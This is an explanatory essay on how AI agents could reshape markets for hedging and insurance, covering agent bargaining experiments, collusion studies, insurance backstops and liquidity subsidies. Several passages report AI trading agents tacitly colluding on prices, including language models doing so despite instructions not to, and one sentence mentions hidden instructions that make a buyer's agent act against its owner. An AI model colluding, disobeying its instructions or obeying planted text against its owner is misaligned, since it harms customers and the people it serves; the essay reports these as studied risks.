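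Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

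People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. As in Project Swap, the model mattered more than the instructions, and telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices.

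The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and a couple of dollars on a second-hand item is easy to overlook. But a bad financial contract may be even harder to spot. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of paying out each year, and another at the same price has only a 1% chance. After ten years, 82% of people with the better policy will have received nothing, compared with 90% of those with the worse one, so few of them could tell from experience which they had bought.

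The rules of a market also affect how much people gain from having a stronger agent. Chen and colleagues simulated six markets in which a monitor supplied evidence. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, people represented by Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 units more per market than those represented by the weaker Haiku. When it earned money for every report, the gap was 2.9 units, which could have been chance. Better evidence made the market more useful but also gave the stronger agents more to exploit.

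### When trading agents stop competing

Customers who can't judge a price may still get a fair one if the agents on the other side compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market of several informed traders that learn by trial and error, and found that the traders often don't compete.

Suppose nine agents know that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. The price rises by one cent for every 1,000 contracts they buy, and they all pay the final price. If each buys 1,000, the price reaches 59 cents and each makes $10. If they hold back and buy only 500 each, the price stops at 54.5 cents and each makes $27.50. But any one of them could then make $50 by buying 1,000 while the others still bought 500, so we might expect them to stop holding back.

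In the simulations, the agents usually earned more than traders who compete with each other would, even though they could not communicate and remembered only the previous period's price and asset value. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each action and mostly chooses the action with the highest score.

When there was little random trading and prices followed the asset's value only loosely, the agents learned to punish each other. They traded gently while the price stayed near its expected level, and aggressively after it moved too far from that level. The threat of lower profits for everyone discouraged each agent from trading aggressively before then.

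In noisier or more efficient markets, Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders can't sustain collusion by punishing defectors. The AI agents still traded cautiously, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a cautious trade earns $1 every time, while an aggressive one earns $5 or loses $2 with equal probability, for an average of $1.50. An algorithm that weights recent results heavily may try the aggressive trade, lose $2 and never try it again. If it wins $5 instead, it keeps trading aggressively until its first loss. Over time all the agents become cautious, which Dou and colleagues call collusion through "artificial stupidity".

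In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices less informative. In the example of the nine agents, someone who read the price as a probability would underestimate the true probability by 5.5 percentage points instead of one. The theory also predicts that collusion by punishment gets easier as the number of informed traders falls. A new market in one town's rents might have only three or four, so the small markets that AI could make possible may also be the most vulnerable to it.

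In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that traders can't collude without an agreement or any intention to do wrong. This matters in law, where liability often depends on an agreement, but it matters less to a hedger, who gets the same poor price either way.

A stronger reason for caution is that these are simple algorithms in an artificial market. They all used the same method with identical settings, too, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't essential. Dou and colleagues argue that no trader would want to upgrade, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems to overestimate traders' patience, since the first to upgrade could earn more until the others caught up.

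Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations that found signs of algorithmic collusion after pricing software arrived in 2017. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models tacitly colluded on prices even when instructed not to. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* describes an April 2026 report warning that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination.

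Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling trading or pricing agents might profit from making them good at keeping prices high. Customers would pay more for such agents and wouldn't need to speak to their competitors. But other research they cite suggests that forcing algorithms to keep trying new actions pushes prices back towards the competitive level, so designers can reduce at least some kinds of collusion.

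### Forecasts that divide the insured

An agent rewarded for an insurer's profit would also look for better forecasts of who will claim. Suppose 1,000 households each seem to have a 2% chance of losing $50,000, and every insurer charges them the fair price of $1,000. One insurer's agent then discovers that 100 of the households have a 15% chance of the loss, while the other 900 have about a 0.56% chance.

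The insurer offers the safer households cover for $500 each. Their expected loss is only $278 each, so it makes $200,000 a year from them. Its rivals are left with the riskier households, who pay $1,000 each but cost $7,500 each, so the rivals have to raise their price to $7,500. Everyone can still buy insurance, but the riskier households now pay an extra $6,500 a year because nobody had insured them against turning out to be high-risk. With a perfect forecast, only the 20 households about to suffer the loss would want cover, and no insurer could profitably sell it to them.

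This is a gradual version of the flood forecast that ruined Anna and Ben's agreement. The insurer gains $200,000 from information that prevents no losses and protects no one. The agent's search makes money by reducing how much risk people share, unless the riskier households can use the forecast to reduce their losses or a government forbids insurers to use it to set prices.

Markets reward other information in a similar way. A trader can profit by learning a company's results an hour before everyone else, though the public would have found out anyway. Chen and colleagues say that no current market mechanism matches the private reward for information to its social value, citing a 2026 European Central Bank review of AI in financial markets by Álvaro Cartea and co-authors. The review describes the design of rules for markets full of AI agents as important and largely unstudied.

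### Agents built on the same model

If many agents run on the same model, they may all try to take the same side of a contract. Suppose 1,000 agents each decide whether to buy or sell a contract on next year's rents. If they choose independently, with equal odds of buying or selling, the numbers of buyers and sellers usually differ by no more than a few dozen. But if 600 follow one model's forecast that rents will rise and the other 400 split evenly, there are 800 buyers and 200 sellers. A market maker then has to take the other side of 600 trades or raise the price sharply.

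The economists at the European Stability Mechanism fear that small investors who take advice from AI will herd like this. Gong argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how varied and closely connected they are. In the ECB simulations, language-model agents behaved differently from one another, which suggests that such agents may herd less than the example assumes.

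Hedgers can also gain from trading when their agents make the same forecasts. A tenant loses if rents rise unexpectedly and a landlord loses if they fall, so both can reduce their risk by taking opposite sides of a contract on rents. Shared forecasts could even help, because in Simsek's model people who disagree use contracts on national income to bet, while without disagreement the same contracts reduce risk. A shared AI model is more dangerous when its users all carry the same risk, as homeowners do, or when it makes the same mistake about all of them.

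According to the no-trade theorem, rational people who start with the same beliefs won't trade on private information alone, since an offer to sell suggests the seller knows something bad about the asset. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, ask whether limited computing power could make AI agents trade anyway.

In their model, each of two agents commits to a pattern of moves that repeats forever, and an agent with more computing power uses a longer pattern. In the game of matching pennies, both players show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both patterns are two moves long, a player who loses any round can switch to a pattern that wins them all, so the players never settle on a pair of patterns.

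If one pattern has two moves and the other has three, every move in one meets every move in the other exactly once over six rounds. Nobody can then beat a player who shows heads half the time. A three-move pattern can't contain exactly half heads, but the imbalance becomes negligible as patterns get longer.

Li and Deng prove that two extremely powerful agents of almost equal power can reach a stable outcome in every two-player game of this kind if their pattern lengths always differ slightly. If the lengths are identical, the agents may fail to reach one in some games. If agents can pretend to be weaker than they are, matching pennies has no stable outcome. Li and Deng interpret a stable outcome as "no trade" and endless switching as trade.

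Li and Deng's theorem is better evidence about whether identical agents stop changing strategy than about whether they would trade a missing contract. Its game has no contract or price, neither player has private information, and neither can react to the other once the patterns begin. Players who keep changing strategy aren't necessarily buying or selling anything. The no-trade theorem doesn't rule out hedging, such as the deal between the tenant and the landlord.

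### Agents on the buyer's side

The most promising way to counter a builder's agent may be an agent that works for the buyer. Few households could work out what a structured note is worth, but an agent could calculate it in seconds with Henderson and Pearson's methods.

A household's agent could also bargain by refusing to buy. Suppose a policy costs an insurer $20 to provide and is worth $100 to the household. An insurer without competitors could charge close to $100 and still sell the policy. If the agent recommends the policy only at $40 or less, the insurer does better to charge $40 and make $20 than to sell nothing. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser lowers a monopolist's price by recommending selectively in this way.

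Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, expects AI to provide cheap, personal financial advice and thinks its benefits in finance will probably outweigh its dangers. People have begun to ask for such advice. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a Dutch regulator reported in November 2026 that one in seven Dutch consumers had used AI assistants for financial questions in the past year.

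But buyers need to know whose interests an agent serves. A broker could give them one for free that favours whichever products pay the broker the highest commission. Brunnermeier warns that people may be unable to translate an agent's decisions into terms they understand, so they couldn't check what it was trying to achieve. Brunnermeier treats this as an extreme scenario worth preparing for, and recommends keeping some markets separate as a fallback.

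Builders can also search for weaknesses in buyers' agents. Anthropic warns that sellers may compete for agents' attention as they now do for people's, or hide instructions that make an agent act against its owner. Suppose a buyer's agent misses one in every 1,000 bad products. A builder that tries 10,000 bad designs will find about ten that get through. If all households' agents run on the same model, those ten will fool all of them. But if households use three models whose errors are unrelated, a design that fools one has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling both of the others.

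Chen and colleagues cite a related finding that decisions can get worse overall when many people adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each person alone. A household might therefore do better to consult two different agents than to pay for the best one.

Buyers can also move to markets whose rules suit them. Investors on the Euronext Amsterdam stock exchange have shifted much of their trading from the continuous market, where speed is an advantage, to a daily closing auction. The continuous market's share of their trading in large companies fell from 65% in 2020 to under 45% in 2025. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, handling orders in batches at a single price turned an average loss for slow traders into a gain. But slow traders still lost slightly when Claude agents were in the market.

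### Cheaper designs need fewer customers

AI could also make it worthwhile to build contracts that only a few people need. The income swap between North and South cost $200,000 to develop, so it needed 16,000 households paying $12.50 each to recover that cost within a year. If agents cut the cost to $2,000, it would need only 160 households. That may be too few to trade with each other, but an agent could quote prices to them if someone supplied the money.

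This weakens the argument about search, which assumed that a builder launches only its most profitable design. A builder with room for only ten products will choose the ten that earn the most. But if adding another costs almost nothing, the builder has reason to offer any product that covers its own costs. A useful contract can then be listed even if it earns less than a football bet, as Kalshi's economic contracts show.

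Listing a contract doesn't ensure that anyone can trade it at a good price. Bets also become cheaper to design, and an agent allocating a market maker's money for the highest return would usually prefer bets because they settle sooner. A useful long-term contract could then be listed but too expensive to use.

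## What has brought useful contracts into being, and could AI builders copy it?

Even a well-designed contract is useless to hedgers if it is too expensive to trade. Regular government sales made inflation-linked bonds cheap enough to trade, and Kenyan farmers bought crop insurance once they could pay for it at harvest. A government can also bear the worst losses, a lender can build the hedge into a mortgage, a regulator can keep out contracts that people would mostly use to gamble, and a sponsor can pay for liquidity. AI agents could help with each of these remedies, but usually not with the most expensive part.

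### Public backing for terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them about $60 billion in today's money. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, bore about two-thirds of that, and most of them then cut their terrorism cover drastically or stopped offering it. By early 2002, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from most commercial policies. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2004), in *Challenges for Terrorism Risk Insurance in the United States*, report that Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, about 276 times as much per dollar of cover.

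Insurers struggled to estimate the risk of terrorism because they had few past attacks to learn from, governments kept their intelligence secret, and terrorists could change their targets in response to new security measures. A single attack could also ruin an insurer. Adverse selection can't explain the collapse, because an airport knows little more than its insurer about the next attack. Property developers, at least, wanted cover, and complained that lenders wouldn't finance buildings without it.

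The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and in return the government promises to pay part of the losses from a large attack. Under the current terms, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the government pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack and the industry's terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears its own losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved, and the government pays 80% of the rest. For example, an insurer with $2 billion in these premiums that loses $1.4 billion would bear the first $400 million and a fifth of the other $1 billion, and the government would pay $800 million.

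Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, the Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance. If an attack costs insurers $40 billion and the government pays $15 billion of it, the Treasury must collect $21 billion, or 140% of what it paid. For attacks that cost up to about $53 billion, the programme works like a loan that commercial policyholders repay. Taxpayers bear a larger share of bigger losses. If an attack costs $90 billion and the government pays $50 billion, the Treasury has to recover only about $19 billion, though it may choose to collect more.

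The programme brought the market back. Between 60% and 80% of eligible business now includes terrorism cover, depending on the measure. Insurers collected an estimated $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the cover as generally available and affordable. The government has never paid a claim, because the Treasury has never certified an attack.

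Even so, the programme has a cost, since the government has carried a large risk for more than twenty years without charging for it. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan noted that private reinsurers couldn't compete with free cover, and recommended that the government charge a premium. Congress had meant the programme to last three years while private companies prepared to take over, but those companies have done little to replace it. According to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, insurers' exclusions took effect automatically when the programme lapsed for 12 days around the start of 2015. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reports that the Senate voted in September to extend the programme to 2034. The House had passed a different version in June, so the two chambers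 still had to agree on a text.

AI builders will need similar backing for any risk that hits all their customers at once. Sellers of inflation baskets for a million households would have to deposit about $2 billion, and a government promise to cover the worst years could replace much of that money. An agent could write the policies and estimate the losses, but unlike a government, it can't tax people later to pay for losses today. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan believe private markets can't match this power to spread losses over future taxpayers.

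A profit-seeking agent could also exploit free government backing by looking for policies that earn premiums in most years and lose heavily only when the government covers most of the losses. The insurer's own share of the losses limits this, and charging the insurer more to back riskier policies would limit it further.

People may also refuse to buy protection if they expect the government to rescue them anyway. The Hamilton Project suggests that this expectation might stop states and towns from insuring their tax revenue. It describes a proposal by Akash Deep and Robert Lawrence for a federal fund that would collect premiums from states and towns and pay them when their tax base shrank. Such a fund could work only if Congress refused to rescue states and towns that hadn't joined, which would be difficult during a recession.

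### Mortgages that adjust to house prices

People don't have to look for a hedge if it comes with something they already buy. Roughly a third of American terrorism cover still comes inside a broader policy at no separate charge, and a shared-equity mortgage would similarly include a hedge on the value of the house.

Suppose a family has a $400,000 house and a $320,000 mortgage, and the debt changes by half the percentage change in their city's house-price index. If the house and the index both fall by 20%, the debt falls by 10%, or $32,000. The family keeps $32,000 of its $80,000 stake, whereas with an ordinary mortgage it would have nothing left. If both rise by 10%, the debt rises by 5%, or $16,000, and the family keeps $24,000 of its $40,000 gain. The family settles the difference when it sells or refinances.

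The lender takes on the risk that the family sheds. If it has made 10,000 of these loans, a 20% fall in house prices reduces what borrowers owe it by $320 million. Fewer defaults would offset some of that loss, because owners who still have equity in their homes are less likely to default. To pass on the remaining risk, the lender would need investors who want to own housing risk, and the Chicago futures never attracted enough of them.

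American tax law favoured ordinary mortgages, so in 2008 Andrew Caplin and three co-authors proposed that owners with shared-equity mortgages also get a deduction. This would have cost the Treasury some revenue. Private lenders didn't take up the idea, and they still rarely offered indexed mortgages when Hartman-Glaser and Hébert studied them in 2019.

The British government, however, made similar loans on a large scale. From 2013 to 2023, its Help to Buy scheme lent buyers of new homes in England up to 20% of the price, and later up to 40% in London. Buyers owed the same percentage of whatever the home was worth when they repaid. Someone who borrowed £60,000 towards a £300,000 home would owe only £48,000 if it lost a fifth of its value. Several hundred thousand households took these loans. Most of them probably wanted help with a deposit rather than a hedge, so the scheme's popularity is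 weak evidence of demand for protection. But it shows that people will accept a loan whose balance follows the price of their home if it solves a problem they already have and someone is willing to fund it.

AI agents could write a mortgage like this for any city and explain it to the borrower, but they couldn't change the tax rules or supply the investors. Bundling the hedge with the loan also makes its price easier to hide. An extra half percentage point of interest on $320,000 costs $1,600 a year, and a family might not realise that this pays for protection. The family's own agent could ask every lender for two quotes, one with the adjustment and one without.

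### Approving contracts by their purpose

Insurance law requires buyers to have an insurable interest, meaning that they stand to lose if the insured event happens. People can therefore insure their own house but not a stranger's. Britain introduced this rule in the eighteenth century to stop people from betting through insurance policies.

The United States had a looser version of the rule for futures. Posner and Weyl (2012), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, explain that before 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for a new contract. To get it, the exchange had to show that the contract served an economic purpose, such as hedging, and that people wouldn't use it mainly to speculate. Posner and Weyl call this test ill-defined. The CFTC had already relaxed its requirements before Congress changed the law in 2000.

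The test could keep a contract off the market, but approval didn't ensure that people would trade it. Exchanges launched futures on commercial paper in 1977 and on consumer prices in 1985, when new contracts still needed approval. Both had an obvious use as hedges, but they failed because too few people traded them.

Posner and Weyl want to revive the idea in a stricter form. No firm could sell a new financial product, even to professionals, until a government agency had approved it, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In their 2013 version, the agency would approve a product if people would probably use it more for insurance than for gambling. If the answer was unclear, the agency could consider other effects, such as whether the product helps investors direct money to better businesses.

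The agency would have to predict how people will use a product that doesn't exist yet. Posner and Weyl suggest using data on past products to estimate what attracts speculators. They also borrow Simsek's idea of asking professional forecasters what the product is worth, because there is little to bet on if the forecasters agree.

This method could reject some of the contracts that economists most want. In Simsek's model, contracts on national income add risk when disagreement about growth is large enough, and forecasters disagree about American growth far more than that. An agency that relied on their forecasts would therefore reject Shiller's macro markets. That would be a mistake if most buyers were pension funds following a fixed rule, but the agency couldn't know in advance whether they would be.

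Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for Financial Innovation*, thinks the comparison with medicines fails. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but after 400 years of trading in shares and options, economists still can't agree on what counts as speculation in them. Cochrane adds that many new products start as a private deal between a bank and one client, and other people later find different uses for them. So even an accurate description of the first customer's purpose may be a poor guide to how most people will eventually use the product.

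Cochrane also defends speculators because they make it easier for everyone else to trade. If 100 firms can afford to use a contract only because 900 speculators share the trading costs, the contract would fail a simple count of users, since 90% of them are speculating. Posner and Weyl could reply that the agency should compare benefits and costs instead of counting traders, but benefits and costs are harder to measure.

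Officials might also be too cautious. Truth on the Market's *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* (2012) argues that officials would consider the personal consequences of approving something harmful. They would probably get less blame for blocking something useful, because nobody would see the good it could have done. The article cites Massachusetts regulators, who once banned the sale of Apple's first public shares because they thought the price was too high.

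Regulators could avoid some of the guesswork by letting an exchange list a contract for a two-year trial and then checking who had used it. But brokers often don't know what else their clients own, so trading records alone wouldn't identify the hedgers. AI agents might help. A tenant's agent could show the exchange a lease and get a lower fee for buying protection against rising rents. Speculators could still take the other side, because only the hedger would need to prove a risk, just as the buyer of an insurance policy needs an insurable interest but the insurer doesn't. The exchange would have to protect the documents and detect forgeries, which could cost more than a small hedge is worth.

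An agency could not review products one at a time on an exchange like Kalshi, which has millions of parlays. It would have to approve whole categories or use AI to do the reviews. In either case, a builder's agents could search for gambling products that barely meet the agency's definition of insurance.

### The price of guaranteed liquidity

A sponsor could avoid judging each contract's purpose and simply pay for the liquidity that hedgers need. Hanson's market scoring rule, which can quote prices without any human traders, makes it possible to calculate the cost. In a market with n possible outcomes, let q₁ to qₙ be the number of contracts sold on each outcome. The rule keeps a running total,

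C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

and a trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases C. Each contract pays $1 if its outcome happens.

Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b ln n, so by the end the sponsor has collected C − b ln n from traders. It owes $1 for each contract on the outcome that happened. C is always at least as large as the number of those contracts, so the sponsor can't lose more than b ln n, which is about 0.69b with two outcomes and about 2.3b with ten.

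Suppose a company would lose $1 million if a certain law passed. It wants to buy a million contracts that pay $1 each if the law passes, and the sponsor wants this purchase to move the price only from 50 to 60 cents. In a market with two outcomes, that requires

1,000,000 ÷ b = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405,

so b has to be about 2.47 million. The sponsor could then lose 0.693 × 2.47 million, or about $1.71 million. The table compares this market with one that a sponsor might set up just to get a forecast.

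| | Forecasting market | Hedging market |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1,000 | 2.47 million |
| Contracts that move the price from 50 to 60 cents | 405 | 1 million |
| Cost of buying those contracts | $223 | $550,000 |
| Most the sponsor can lose | $693 | $1.71 million |

In the forecasting market, someone who knows the true chance is 60% can spend $223 to correct the price and expect to make about $20. That profit wouldn't pay for an analyst's time, but it might more than cover the cost of running an AI agent. The same market is almost useless to the company, because 405 contracts would cover less than a two-thousandth of its possible loss.

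The sponsor of the hedging market won't usually lose the full $1.71 million. If 50 cents was the right price and the company is the only customer, the sponsor makes about $50,000 on average, because the company pays an average of 55 cents per contract. The sponsor loses money when other traders learn more about the law and keep buying or selling until the price reflects what they've learned. If the market closes at an accurate price of 90 or 10 cents, the sponsor loses about $900,000 on average. It could lose less by closing the market before much news arrives, but then the company couldn't sell its contracts if its plans changed.

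The company gains much less than that. If it is worth $5 million, the mean-variance model with γ at 3 implies that it would pay up to $75,000 to remove the risk. After paying $50,000 more than the contracts are worth on average, it is only $25,000 better off. A sponsor that lost $900,000 to help one company gain $25,000 would be wasting money unless the public also got a valuable forecast.

The sponsor gets much better value when there are hedgers on both sides. Another company, which would lose $1 million if the law failed, can buy a million of the opposite contracts, and this brings the price back to 50 cents. A third company can then hedge on the same terms as the first. The sponsor's possible loss stays at $1.71 million however many of these pairs arrive. So a subsidy can support a lot of hedging if buyers and sellers are roughly balanced but arrive at different times. The subsidy would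 quickly become very expensive in a market like house-price futures, where most hedgers want to sell.

### A simulated sponsor with a fixed budget

A sponsor also has to decide how to divide its budget between liquidity and other parts of the market. Chen and colleagues simulated this choice in *The Market Is the Reward*. Their sponsor had 400 units to spend on up to 60 contracts, each on whether a given dataset would come out within 12 days. It could pay for evidence about the release, liquidity under Hanson's rule, and careful checks on the final result. Each market had thirty simulated traders, of whom ten used strong agents, ten used weak agents, and ten traded slowly on their own.

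The sponsor's stated objective was accurate prices. For each contract, the researchers took the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a release as 1 and no release as 0, and measured how far trading reduced it. If a contract started at 50%, ended at 80%, and the dataset was released, it scored 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Each contract settled wrongly lowered the score by half a point. The sponsor also had to choose a design in which the slow traders lost no more than 2 units on average.

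Chen and colleagues compared two ways of running the market on the same budget. In one, the monitor produced as many reports as possible, the market maker minimised its losses and the exchange maximised trading volume. In the other, the sponsor chose all the settings together to get the highest score. Choosing them together raised the average score by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69, and gave a better result in 37 of 40 simulated markets.

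Almost all of the gain seems to have come from the sponsor's rule of handling orders in batches at a single price. With continuous trading instead and everything else unchanged, the sponsor's design scored only 2.53, slightly worse than when each part pursued its own goal. Batches made no difference when there were no slow traders. Chen and colleagues assumed, but did not show, that an exchange seeking volume would choose continuous trading, so the 79% depends heavily on that assumption.

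The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance, and an important one failed. They expected planning evidence and final checks together to help more when evidence was more useful for settling contracts, but the benefit fell from 3.0 points to −0.3 as evidence became more useful. Batches also stopped protecting the slow traders in six further markets where Claude models read the news, though they still improved the overall score there.

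Nobody has run these tests with real people. Chen and colleagues chose every setting in the simulation themselves, and they didn't check whether averaging the agents' forecasts would have been as accurate and cheaper. The objective also didn't count the benefit of moving risk to someone better able to bear it. A sponsor following that objective would have no reason to pay for the hedging market in the table if the forecasting market's prices were equally accurate.

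### Who would set the objective, and who would pay?

If an exchange chose the objective, it would probably choose something close to volume or profit. Chen and colleagues want the objective stated openly, with a condition that nobody is worse off than in a reference case such as the existing market. They also would not let whoever profits from trading decide how contracts settle, even if one AI system could do both jobs more cheaply. But they acknowledge that a capable agent is not enough to decide whose interests count.

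A central bank, university or charity could afford to sponsor forecasts. With b at 1,000, opening 1,000 two-outcome markets would lose the sponsor at most about $693,000. The sponsor could choose questions for their importance instead of their appeal to gamblers, and anyone could read the resulting forecasts.

Hedging costs far more, so a government or the hedgers themselves would have to pay. For terrorism insurance, Congress chose the objective. After an attack of moderate size, most of the money would come from businesses that buy commercial insurance, including those that had declined terrorism cover. Making these businesses pay is easier to justify when a lack of insurance would harm other people, for instance by stopping construction, than when only the hedgers would benefit.

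Hedgers could fund a liquidity guarantee themselves if the protection is valuable enough. Suppose the 20,000 households in North and South put up $1.71 million to guarantee liquidity for their income swap, which might be enough because the two regions want opposite sides. Each household would contribute about $86 and would lose all of it only in the worst case. That is a reasonable price for a swap worth $375 a year to each household. If the swap were worth only $34 a year, losing the contribution would cancel out two and a half years of benefits.

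An association of hedgers could hire an AI company to build the market, and pay it only for contracts held by members who had proved that they face the risk the contract covers. This would make it harder for the company to earn the money by passing one risk back and forth between two accounts. But someone would have to form the association and persuade thousands of households to contribute before the market existed.
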